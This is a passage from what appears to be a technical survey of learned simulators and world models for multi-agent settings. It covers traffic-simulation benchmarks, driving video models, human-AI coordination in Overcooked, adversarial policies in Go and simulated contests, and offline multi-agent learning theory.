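*Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIMA, a more recent simulator for teams with a shared reward. DIMA is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction in small steps. Each step receives the current state and one agent's action, so the network never has to process the whole joint action at once. In the first step, the noise contains no information about the next state, so the best guess given one agent's action is an average over what its teammates usually did, as in a one-agent model. DIMA assumes dynamics under which the later steps add the missing information. Replacing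 one teammate and measuring the prediction error would be a good test of that assumption.

DIMA doesn't need to predict the agents' actions, because the same program trains the whole team and can run every agent's current policy inside the simulator. On simulated robot bodies and pairs of robot hands, DIMA predicted the dynamics more accurately than earlier multi-agent simulators and led to higher rewards. A partner from outside the team would require a separate behaviour model.

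### Making the simulator depend on recent behaviour

Another approach is to keep one network but give it information about how the agents have been behaving. The policy-conditioned simulator that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 does this for a single agent. A recurrent network summarises the agent's recent behaviour in a vector, and an additional training objective makes the vector useful for predicting the agent's next action, so that it captures the agent's policy.

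In tests on 11 policies absent from the training data, this simulator predicted returns more accurately than an ordinary one. Its advantage grew when the training data came from more varied policies. Adjusting to a new policy helped most when that policy differed moderately from the recorded ones, and helped less when it differed more.

In a separate comparison on three simulated robots, the average error in predicted returns was 0.51 for the ordinary simulator and 0.21 for the policy-conditioned one. Adding a recurrent network to the ordinary simulator reduced its error to 0.37, so nearly half of the improvement may have come from memory alone. Without the action-prediction objective, the policy-conditioned simulator's error was 0.36, which suggests that representing the policy accounted for much of the rest.

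The policy-conditioned simulator was also more useful for picking the best of 20 versions of a policy. Its picks achieved 72% of the possible gain over the average version. The ordinary simulator's picks achieved 12%, less than always picking the last version (30%). *WHALE* (2024) extends this kind of conditioning to simulators that generate images, and identifies differences between policies as a primary source of simulators' errors on new cases.

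With several agents, the same idea would mean that a one-agent model also receives a summary of its partners' recent actions. If the recordings included both versions of Robot 2's software, such a model could learn to predict 0.74 for the old version and 0.18 for the new one. For a partner that pushes 40% of the time, the network would have to interpolate, whereas a factored simulator can calculate 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. Conditioning is more attractive when the log lacks the others' actions but contains signs of their behaviour. The single-agent tests don't show how well conditioning works with partners.

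### Preparing for policies that nobody has specified

An engineer may have to train the physical model before knowing who the partners will be. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the single-agent version of this problem, in which a simulator must be accurate for many unknown policies.

Their simplest example is a ball at height y. A controller pushes it by an amount a, and its next height is y + a plus noise. The controller tries to keep the ball near 62.5 and uses a push of about (62.5 − y)/15. In its recordings, y is therefore close to 62.5 − 15a, and the next height is close to

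y + a = 62.5 − 14a.

A model can fit the recordings fairly well with the expression on the right, which implies that a stronger upward push makes the ball go lower. A network trained in the ordinary way made this mistake. The log is complete, since it contains both the height and the push, but the controller hardly ever used different pushes at the same height.

The proposed remedy treats training as a game between the simulator and an imaginary policy. The policy searches for states and actions where the simulator's predictions are worst, and the simulator then trains with more weight on those cases. In symbols, training looks for the model M that minimises

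max over β of E[ω_β(s, a) · loss of M],

where the average is over the recorded data and ω_β is how much more often the policy β would produce the pair (s, a) than the recorded policy did. Since nobody can run β in the real environment, the practical algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the weights. It gives more weight to transitions where simulated and recorded data differ, or where the environment itself is more random.

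In the ball task, GALILEO's error was slightly higher than that of ordinary training on the original controller's data, but much lower for controllers with distant targets. GALILEO also correctly predicted the direction of the ball's response. Further experiments on simulated control tasks and a commercial system tested new policies for the decision-maker, not new partners.

For several agents, the imaginary policy could choose the whole joint action, which would train T̂ to make predictions for any partner. But the method couldn't supply missing cases, and its theory assumes every action has some chance of occurring in every state. In the door log with 10% random actions, Robot 1 pushes alone about 48 times in 1,000 attempts. Giving each of those attempts about five times its normal weight would balance the four joint actions, but the estimate for solo pushes would still be based on about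 48 attempts.

### Agents that respond to the change itself

Even an accurate behaviour model can fail if the change under study leads the other agents to adopt new decision rules. The economist Robert Lucas made the classic statement of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas argued that these equations partly described people's decision rules, which depend on the policy people expect. A new policy can therefore change the equations economists use to evaluate it.

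One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In his account, firms produce more after an unexpected rise in prices because they mistake it for higher demand for their own goods, so past data show that inflation goes with higher employment. If the government makes higher inflation a permanent policy, firms come to expect it and the gain in employment disappears.

Many economists responded by modelling what they expected to remain stable, people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving behaviour from those. A factored simulator can do the same by keeping the physical model and the agents' goals fixed and recalculating the agents' policies after a change. Step 1 of the algorithm then works out which policy each agent would choose, instead of fitting a policy to its old actions.

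*Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses a causal graph that includes the agents' policies as variables to distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made after. Each policy has arrows from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing it, which may include the other agents' policies. An intervention made before that choice can change several policies through these arrows, an effect that an ordinary behaviour model can't represent.

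Suppose each robot's owner gains 1 if the door opens, loses 0.2 each time their own robot pushes, and chooses its policy accordingly. Pushing is then worthwhile if the other robot pushes more than 25% of the time. In one stable arrangement, both robots always push and the door opens with probability 0.9. In the other, both always wait and it opens with probability 0.1. There is also a third arrangement, in which each robot pushes exactly 25% of the time and the door opens with probability 0.15. Rationality alone doesn't determine which of these will happen, so the simulator has to allow for all three.

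Suppose both robots have been waiting, and an engineer makes Robot 1 push in a random half of the steps. If Robot 2's owner doesn't know, Robot 2 keeps waiting and the door opens with probability 0.1. If the engineer announces the change first, a push by Robot 2 raises the chance of an open door by 0.4 on average and carries a penalty of only 0.2, so its owner makes it push every time and the door opens with probability 0.50. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases in which each agent knows about only some of the interventions. It also evaluates questions over all rational outcomes instead of assuming a single one.

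These predictions require a correct model of what the other agents want. If a push costs Robot 2's owner 0.5 instead of 0.2, the announcement has no effect and the door opens with probability 0.1, not 0.50. The predictions could also be wrong if the owner responds slowly or chooses badly. Retraining the behaviour model on new recordings, as AORPO does, would eventually correct them, but only after the engineer had made the change.

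## Evidence from traffic simulators

Testing a new driving program in simulation requires simulating everyone else on the road. The recordings show how people drove around the car that collected the data, but the new program may brake earlier than that car did, leave a smaller gap, or turn where it went straight. The simulated drivers then have to respond as real drivers would to a car that the simulator doesn't control. Most of the difficulty lies in the factored simulator's behaviour model, because the motion of an ordinary car over a few seconds is comparatively easy to calculate.

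Two simple ways of simulating other cars fail in opposite ways. The first replays their recorded paths. If the test car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind does not react and drives into it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes other drivers seem much more aggressive than they are. The second method gives every car a hand-written rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration according to its speed and the gap ahead. Cars that follow such rules give way too readily, so a driving program could succeed in the simulator by pushing in.

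### The Waymo challenge and its realism score

Waymo, a self-driving car company, opened the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to compare traffic simulators. For each scene, entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians to simulate. Their software simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in 0.1-second steps, because traffic could develop in many ways from the same start.

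The rules require one policy for the test car and a separate traffic model for everyone else. At each step, both receive the scene so far, but neither receives the other's next move. An engineer can therefore, in principle, replace the test car's policy and keep the traffic model. This separation is a version of Ghosh's decentralized-policy axiom, and it is reasonable because each step lasts only a tenth of a second.

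The realism score compares the simulated traffic with what happened next in the recording, using nine measurements. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions), and two relate to the map (distance to the road edge and leaving the road). For each measurement, the scoring program makes a histogram of the values from the 32 simulations and uses it to estimate the probability of each recorded value. The score for that measurement is the geometric mean of these probabilities over time. The overall score is a weighted average, in which collisions and leaving the road counted double in 2023.

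Even a perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1, because the histogram pools all time steps. If a car drove at 5 metres per second half the time and at 10 the other half, a copy of its path gives each speed a probability of only 0.5. Montali and colleagues found that exact copies scored 0.722 overall. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, and cars that simply kept their speed and direction scored 0.287. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, but *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 in the 2024 edition.

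A high score shows that the simulated drivers behave much like the recorded ones when the entrant's own software also controls the test car. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an unfamiliar test car. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing entries with driving programs that the entrants don't control. They also describe entries that discarded simulated futures containing collisions. A bad driving program ought to crash sometimes in a realistic simulator, so discarding those futures makes it look safer than it is.

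A high realism score does not guarantee safe interactions either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of the learned simulator SMART had the highest realism score of the methods compared, 0.755, but a higher collision rate than policies trained by self-play.

### Replacing the simulated test car with the recorded one

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a simulator no longer controls one car. They ran learned simulators on 4,393 recorded scenes, first with the simulator controlling every agent, then with the test car following its recorded path and the simulator controlling every other agent.

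In one scene, the recorded test car stopped as the light turned yellow, but the simulated test car drove through the junction without slowing down. When the test car instead followed its recorded path, the simulated car behind didn't react and ran into it. A driving program trained in this simulator could learn that stopping at a yellow light causes crashes.

Let M be a scene's realism score when the simulator controls everyone, and M̂ the score when the test car follows its recorded path. The change ΔM = M − M̂ is positive if the traffic became less realistic. Schofield and colleagues also calculate ΔM_sim, which leaves the test car out of the scoring. They need both because the recorded path is perfectly realistic, so including it can hide worse behaviour by the others, while leaving it out can hide collisions with the test car. The simulation confusion rate is

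C_s = (number of scenes in which ΔM > τ or ΔM_sim > τ) / (number of scenes).

The threshold τ was set at 0.05, the gap at the time between the leading entry in the Waymo challenge and the simulator TrafficBots V1.5.

| Simulator | Realism score | Simulation confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| GUMP | 0.702 | 0.356 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 0.167 |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.006 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 0.072 |

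GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots, but its confusion rate is more than twice as high. The realism score would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between them if an outside program drives the test car.

Schofield and colleagues attribute the differences to how the simulators are trained. GUMP and TrafficBots train in a closed loop, on their own rollouts. The surrounding cars in the training scenes therefore soon behave as the simulator predicts, and it can learn to avoid conflicts by adjusting both sides of an interaction. SMART trains in an open loop, where each prediction starts from the recorded history, so the surrounding cars always do what real drivers did.

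These simulators differ in other ways too, so comparing them is weak evidence for the explanation. Control dropout tests the explanation better because it changes only the training. During closed-loop training, each agent follows its recorded path instead of the simulator's predictions with some probability (10% in the experiment). This reduced TrafficBots's confusion rate from 0.167 to 0.072 and lowered its realism score by only 0.007. Like Ghosh's random actions, control dropout changes who chooses an agent's action during training, but unlike them it adds no new behaviour, because the substituted paths come from the same recordings.

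The standard scoring covers only some of the road users in a scene. When Schofield and colleagues also scored every road user who influences the test car, the confusion rate for the original TrafficBots rose to 0.248. The test car's interactions with these road users are the ones that most need to be realistic when training a driving program.

However, the traffic didn't always become less realistic when the simulator no longer controlled the test car. TrafficBots's realism, scored without the test car, fell by more than the threshold in 7.6% of scenes but rose by more than the threshold in 6.4%. Schofield and colleagues take such a rise as a sign that the simulator had been driving the test car badly.

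A recorded path is also a mild deviation from what the simulator would have made the test car do. It isn't adversarial, and the other drivers in the scene actually encountered it. The confusion rate can be low even if the other cars don't respond to the test car. If they all replayed their recorded paths, the rate would be about zero, although they would drive into any test car that braked early. SMART doesn't replay paths, but it trains with recorded paths as its input, which makes this test easy for it. Its rate of 0.006 shows that it doesn't need to control the test car, but not how well it would handle a manoeuvre that nobody recorded.

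### When the plan reveals the other driver's decision

A planner can use a forecasting model, rather than a simulation, to predict how another driver will respond to a plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames this as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Its model takes a possible future path for the test car and predicts the other driver's path in a single step. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that this approach makes a planner overconfident because it treats a planned path as if the planner had only observed it.

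In the recordings, the later part of a car's path depends on what the other driver did. A car that speeds into a roundabout often does so because the other driver has already begun to yield, so the path is evidence that the other driver yielded. When a planner generates the same path, the other driver has not yet yielded.

Tang and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crossing point, each 15 metres away. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would arrive first and had the right of way. The robot's plan was to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. In the conditional prediction, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot's car carried out the plan regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes failed to yield and the cars could collide. Even when the human yielded, they started braking much later than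 predicted.

The other driver can respond only to what has already happened, so each predicted reaction should depend only on the steps of the plan taken so far. The rollouts of a factored simulator meet this condition as long as the behaviour model receives only the history. A model that receives the whole plan at once must not use later steps to predict earlier reactions.

Standard accuracy tests favour models that make this mistake, because the test car's real future contains clues about the other driver's decision, and using them reduces errors on held-out recordings. Tang and colleagues propose an additional test that divides the test car's future path into segments and measures how much each one improves the prediction of the other driver's first few steps. They measure this with the Shapley value, a weighted average of the improvement from adding a segment to every possible combination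 of the others. The later segments should have values close to zero.

Trajectron++, a forecasting model that can take a planned path as input, failed this test on recordings of real traffic. Passing it wouldn't show that a model predicts the right response to an unusual plan, since the recordings contain only the paths that people drove.

### Removing vehicles that should not matter

Forecasting models can also depend on road users who have no influence on the driver. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to mark every road user who might affect how the self-driving car drove in each scene from a set of Waymo's recordings. A road user counted as causal if at least one person marked them, and on average 13% of the road users in a scene did. The researchers then deleted all the others and had the models predict the car's path again. If the labels were right,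 the real car would have driven the same way without the deleted road users.

The error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of six predicted paths. Across several versions of three models, the deletions changed a scene's error by an average of 25–38% of its original value. The overall error changed much less. For MultiPath++, it rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the deletions improved the prediction in many scenes and made it worse in others. In most scenes the error changed little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as eight metres.

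The models partly distinguished between causal and non-causal road users. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting the same number of non-causal ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Some of the effect of deleting every non-causal road user may therefore come from the scenes being unusually empty. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that the models overfit to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though the models are given a map.

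Randomly deleting some stationary road users during training only modestly reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++, from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

These tests concern forecasting models, but the entries in the 2023 Waymo challenge were built mainly on such models. A simulated driver with the same weakness could react to a parked car that a real driver would ignore. A low average error on ordinary recordings doesn't rule this out, as the small rise for MultiPath++ shows.

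### Video models trained on safe driving

The simulators described so far represent road users as moving boxes. Driving video models instead generate camera footage from the current view and the planned path of the car carrying the camera. They usually receive no information about what other road users will do next, so they are one-agent models. Their training footage comes mostly from careful drivers, and it contains few crashes because somebody brakes or swerves in time in most dangerous situations.

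*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested driving world models on 100 real crashes. Each model received a camera image from shortly before the crash and the recorded path of the car carrying the camera. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, did so in 86%.

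Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by making the car carrying the camera leave its intended path, for instance by slowing down or stopping. This is a failure to follow the action input, as one would expect from models trained on drivers who nearly always brake in such situations. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. In the rest, the other road user changed course or speed, or vanished. When another vehicle speeds up just in time, the model is reproducing how other drivers behaved in its training data.

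The new model rarely generated false collisions. It did so in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same source as the accident videos, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, and in at most 1% of 100 clips of routine driving. But about 40% of its original training clips show crashes, a far higher share than in real driving, so a planner shouldn't use the model's collision rate as an estimate of the real one.

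The 86% figure may also overstate how well the model predicts crashes. The recorded path it receives probably continues beyond the impact, so a sudden stop or sideways jolt could reveal the crash, much as the plan reveals the other driver's decision in Tang and colleagues' example. All three models received the same path, but only the new one had trained on enough crashes to learn to associate such a jolt with a collision. Its training also gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos. People judged by eye whether each video showed a collision, and a crash can look convincing even if the cars move in physically impossible ways afterwards.

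Tests of decisions are less vulnerable to the problem with the recorded path, because they use the model to compare plans, including ones that nobody carried out. In each of 200 difficult scenes, two driving programs proposed different paths, only one of which succeeded. Choosing between them with the new model's videos gave a driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista's videos and 0.959 for always choosing correctly.

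The experimenters also recorded six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a real van. After the dummy started to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista favoured it at nine. Before the crossing, Vista was always right, and the new model favoured braking too early at three of 30 points. These results are encouraging, but the decision points come from only six trials, so they aren't independent.

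The new model can also take other road users' paths as input, which brings it closer to a joint-action model. For each of 158 scenes, the experimenters generated one version in which another road user moved into conflict with the camera car and another in which the two avoided conflict, for example by the camera car steering aside. The sideways movement in the videos followed the prescribed movement with a fitted slope of 0.96 for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians, where 1 would be exact. The model can therefore show a deviation that an engineer specifies, but this test doesn't measure whether it can predict one.

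Dangerous driving is easier to collect in a conventional simulator, where a crash does no harm. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) combined about four million clips of real driving with 88,000 clips from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. In some of the CARLA clips, the car carrying the camera was driven with random steering and speed. This is close to Ghosh's remedy for missing actions.

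The CARLA clips improved the model's ability to follow a given path. On real recordings from a dataset it was not trained on, the error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real footage scored 0.58 on the same measure, so the clips removed about half of the model's excess error over real footage. They also helped the model choose between two driving programs in 300 difficult scenes, raising the driving score from 69.7 to 74.1. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2.

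The path-following errors come from tests on competent drivers' paths. For dangerous paths, Yang and colleagues asked people which videos looked more realistic and which followed the path better. People preferred ReSim's videos on both questions, but nobody knows what would really have happened in those scenes, so the votes can't show whether the predicted outcomes were right.

Random driving by the camera car also provides no examples of how real people respond to it. According to Montali and colleagues, CARLA controls its other drivers with hand-written rules. A video model can learn from these clips what leaving the road looks like, but any reactions to a reckless driver that it learns from them will come from CARLA's rules.

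## Evidence from agents that meet unfamiliar partners and opponents

Most research on unfamiliar partners and opponents tests policies, not simulators. An experimenter trains an agent with one group of agents, pairs it with another group, and measures the reward. The results show how much reward the agent loses when the others behave differently than in training, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a learned simulator would have failed.

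Reward can fall for several reasons. The new partner may be less helpful. If Robot 2 cuts its pushing from 80% to 10%, Robot 1 will earn less even if it responds perfectly. An agent may also choose badly in an unfamiliar position even with an accurate model of the environment. A good policy can also make a simulator's errors hard to detect. When a push has no penalty, for instance, Robot 1's choice gives no evidence of the simulator's error.

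### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the partner's skill by including agents that trained with the test partner itself. The study uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. The five kitchen layouts make coordination difficult in different ways.

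The researchers recorded people playing together, about 16 games per layout, and split the recordings in half. They trained one network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as a training partner and the other, the "proxy human", as the test partner. The main comparison was between agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) and agents trained with the first imitator.

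The self-play agents earned high rewards when paired with copies of themselves, but when paired with the proxy human they struggled to match even a plain imitator of human play. Agents that had trained with the first imitator did much better with the proxy human, and their rewards came closer to those of agents that had trained with the proxy human itself. Training with the first imitator therefore avoided much of the reward loss seen in the self-play agents.

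A study with 60 people showed the same pattern less strongly. Agents trained with an imitator earned more than the alternatives in three layouts and about as much as the best alternative in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the difference in rewards by learning the agents' habits.

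A planning experiment in two of the layouts comes closest to testing a simulator. The planner had the rules of the game but assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan. It did well with a copy of itself and much worse with the proxy human, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved faster. It improved when the researchers gave it the proxy human's exact policy. When they gave it the first imitator's policy instead, it got stuck in loops with the proxy human. The planner also treated its partner as deterministic, which may have made the loops more likely. In terms of a factored simulator, T̂ was nearly right throughout and only π̂ changed.

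### Varying the partners and the kitchens

An imitator of human play is more erratic than a self-play agent, so it takes its partner into a wider range of states. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, but they thought training on enough different states might recover most of the lost reward. Later researchers have tried several ways to make training more varied.

One widely used method, fictitious co-play (FCP), needs no human data because it trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. However, all these partners learned to maximise the game's reward, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. FCP's partners all make onion soup, so when a person who dislikes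 onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it.

Average rewards can hide such failures. *PopGen* (2026) trains agents with a deliberately varied population. In two of its environments, one of them Overcooked, self-play and FCP agents received zero reward with their worst partners. Agents trained with the varied population had the highest worst-case rewards, but their lead in average reward was less clear because their error bars overlapped with those of the strongest competing method in those same two environments.

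Other researchers vary the environment. Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across many generated kitchens also prepares agents for new partners, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Adding varied partners had not worked well with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners in a method called CECP. Using many kitchens in both stages, they trained self-play agents, then trained a new agent with six of them and their earlier versions.

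The first test of CECP was a task in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents earned about half as much as the CECP agents.

In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two layouts. CECP agents earned the highest average reward, although they had never trained on those layouts and most of their competitors had. The variety of CECP's partners can't fully explain this result. On a measure of how differently members of a population act in the same state, CECP's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 and 0.43 for the partners of two competitors, FCP and CoMeDi.

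CECP also contains a small simulator, a one-agent model that predicts the next state from the agent's own action and a vector z that summarises the history. The prediction task is meant to make z informative, since predicting the next state requires anticipating the partner. The agent doesn't use the predictions to plan. Agents without this task scored lower with unfamiliar partners.

The simulator predicted people's movements better than chance, and was more accurate for people who played well. The vector z also contained information about how far a partner had progressed in training, and this information became clearer during an episode. These results are some evidence that a learned simulator can adapt to strangers, although better than chance is a low standard. Zhang and colleagues note that z captures broad skill rather than a partner's specific intentions.

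Adaptation matters most when the partner changes during a task. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested this in a modified Overcooked by replacing the partner partway through an episode. A version of its agent with a fixed belief-update rule had assigned such a high probability to the first partner's strategy that it couldn't recognise the second's, and its reward fell in the second half. The same could happen to a factored simulator that has observed Robot 2's old software for a long time. Under Bayes' rule, it will need many observations of the new software to reverse its conclusion, unless the program allows for a change.

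### Opponents that learn to exploit a fixed policy

In a competitive game, an agent that has worked out the worst case exactly is safe when its opponent behaves unexpectedly. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to compare this with cooperation. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play well expects 8 and gets 1. An agent trained by self-play has only met opponents like itself, so it may not have worked out the worst case, even in a competitive game.

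*Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained new opponents to beat fixed policies that had learned by self-play in simulated physical contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line while an opponent tries to stop it. The new opponent never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. The new opponent had trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner.

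The opponent could influence the runner only through what the runner observed and through ordinary physical contact. The opponent's unusual posture produced activity in the runner's network unlike anything during normal play. Recordings of the original contests would contain few, if any, opponents that stay on the ground, so a simulator trained on them would have the same gap in its data, and even a joint-action model would have to extrapolate.

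Go separates the physics from the policy more cleanly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. These opponents won more than 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well in the usual sense. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

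KataGo knows the rules of Go, so errors in predicting the next board can't explain its losses. More likely, self-play had rarely produced the positions that led to these losses, and KataGo misjudged them. Failures against new opponents therefore aren't always evidence about simulators. Even with perfect physical dynamics, a planner can make bad decisions, because it still has to choose which moves to consider and evaluate the positions at the end of its search.

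Training on known attacks gave only partial protection. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the earlier attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defences needed to generalise better and training needed more variety. A program that has learned to resist one attack may therefore remain vulnerable to similar ones.

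### Learning from records of old behaviour

Unlike the agents in these experiments, an agent that learns from a fixed log cannot practise before it meets a stranger, and its teammates' policies may have changed since the log was recorded. Jiang and Lu, whose payoff game illustrated this "transition bias", also tested their two adjustments on larger tasks. In one set of tasks, several agents each control some of a simulated robot's joints, and each learns from a log that omits the others' actions. The table compares these agents' average scores with those of an imitator and of BCQ, a standard method for learning from logs.

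| Robot | Imitating the log | BCQ | BCQ with both adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11.3 | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| Walker | 10.0 | 28.8 | 54.4 |
| Hopper | 10.7 | 18.0 | 43.1 |
| Ant | 19.3 | 51.5 | 60.5 |

The adjustments also brought predicted returns closer to the real ones for three of the four robots. The average error fell from 65.8 to 28.1 for Hopper but barely changed for HalfCheetah.

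Results from StarCraft combat tasks suggest that the problem depends on how far the agents move from the recorded behaviour. In one task, the adjustments raised BCQ's reward from 0 to 8.1 when the log contained random play, but only from 19.0 to 19.1 when it contained expert play. Jiang and Lu explain that agents trained on expert data essentially copy the experts, so no agent's behaviour changes much. But the gain from random data also depended on the learning method. With CQL, another standard method, the same adjustments raised the reward only from 10.1 to 10.2. CQL already did well without them, so transition bias can't be the only reason BCQ scored 0.

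If the log does record everyone's actions, a joint-action model is a more direct remedy. Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, point out that teammates learning from a log have to agree on a strategy as well as learn a good one. Suppose two robots must pass each other in a corridor, and in the log they either both keep left or both keep right. Each convention works, but robots that learn separately may choose different ones and collide. Even after agreeing, each robot has to adjust to the other's new behaviour, which the log doesn't show.

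Barde and colleagues let the agents practise together inside a learned simulator. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and uses everyone's current policy, so the teammates' old habits no longer determine what each agent experiences, provided the simulator has learned the physical dynamics correctly. To estimate where it hasn't, the program trains seven simulators, keeps the best five and measures how much they disagree. Agents could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, so the program reduces their reward where the simulators disagree and ends the rollout where they disagree too much.

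On tasks that need close coordination, this method significantly outperformed methods without a simulator, even when each agent saw only part of the state. Because rollouts are limited, agents never practise far from the recorded states and may miss a better strategy elsewhere. Practising together doesn't guarantee the best strategy either, since a pair could still settle on the payoff of 5 in Jiang and Lu's game. The whole team trains together, so the method prepares agents for each other rather than for unfamiliar partners.

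### Why records of equilibrium play are not enough

A simulator can't compensate for joint actions missing from the log. According to *Partial Action Replacement* (2025), methods that learn from multi-agent logs tend to overestimate the value of such actions.

The answer depends on what the agents are trying to learn. Theorists often study the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that a log containing equilibrium play is not enough to learn an equilibrium. They use a game in which each player chooses once and the column player pays the row player the amount in the table. The log contains arbitrarily many examples of three joint actions and none of the fourth.

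| | Column player: b1 | Column player: b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row player: a2 | not in the log | 0.75 |

If the missing payment is 0, the equilibrium is (a1, b1). The row player would receive less by switching to a2, and the column player would pay more by switching to b2. If the missing payment is 1, the equilibrium is (a2, b2), by the same reasoning. The log includes the equilibrium in both cases but doesn't contain enough information to determine which case is true.

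Error is usually measured by adding up what each player could gain by switching strategy alone. This total is 0.75 if the players use the equilibrium for the wrong case. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, it is 0.25 in either case, and no other choice of strategies guarantees a lower total. More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

A single agent can often handle missing data by assuming the worst about anything it hasn't tried. It may overlook a better option, but it can still do about as well as the best policy its data cover. In the game, the two players' worst-case assumptions conflict. The row player, who would receive the missing payment, assumes it is 0 and chooses a1. The column player, who would pay it, assumes it is 1 and chooses b2. Each could then gain 0.25 by switching, whatever the missing payment is.

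Cui and Du show that the log must cover one-sided deviations, meaning every case in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. This is enough for two-player zero-sum games, and no weaker condition is enough for all such games. In a game with several steps, the log must also cover the states these deviations lead to. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites a similar result for games in which the players' interests may partly agree.

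The requirement is much weaker than covering every joint action. If ten agents have five actions each and the equilibrium prescribes one action per agent, the log needs to cover 41 joint actions in each state (the equilibrium and each agent's four deviations from it) instead of almost ten million. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that the condition is circular, because checking whether the log covers these deviations requires knowing the equilibrium. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that even this much coverage is infeasible in large games. Its method therefore prefers solutions for which the data give more confidence that no agent could gain much by deviating.

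In the earlier example with the two robots' owners, both robots pushing was one stable arrangement. To confirm this from a log, an engineer needs records of both robots pushing and of each robot pushing alone, but not of both waiting. If the robots usually push together and each randomizes its actions independently, the random actions will produce solo pushes far more often than joint waits. An engineer who expects both robots to get new software still needs data on joint waits.

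### What the others would have done

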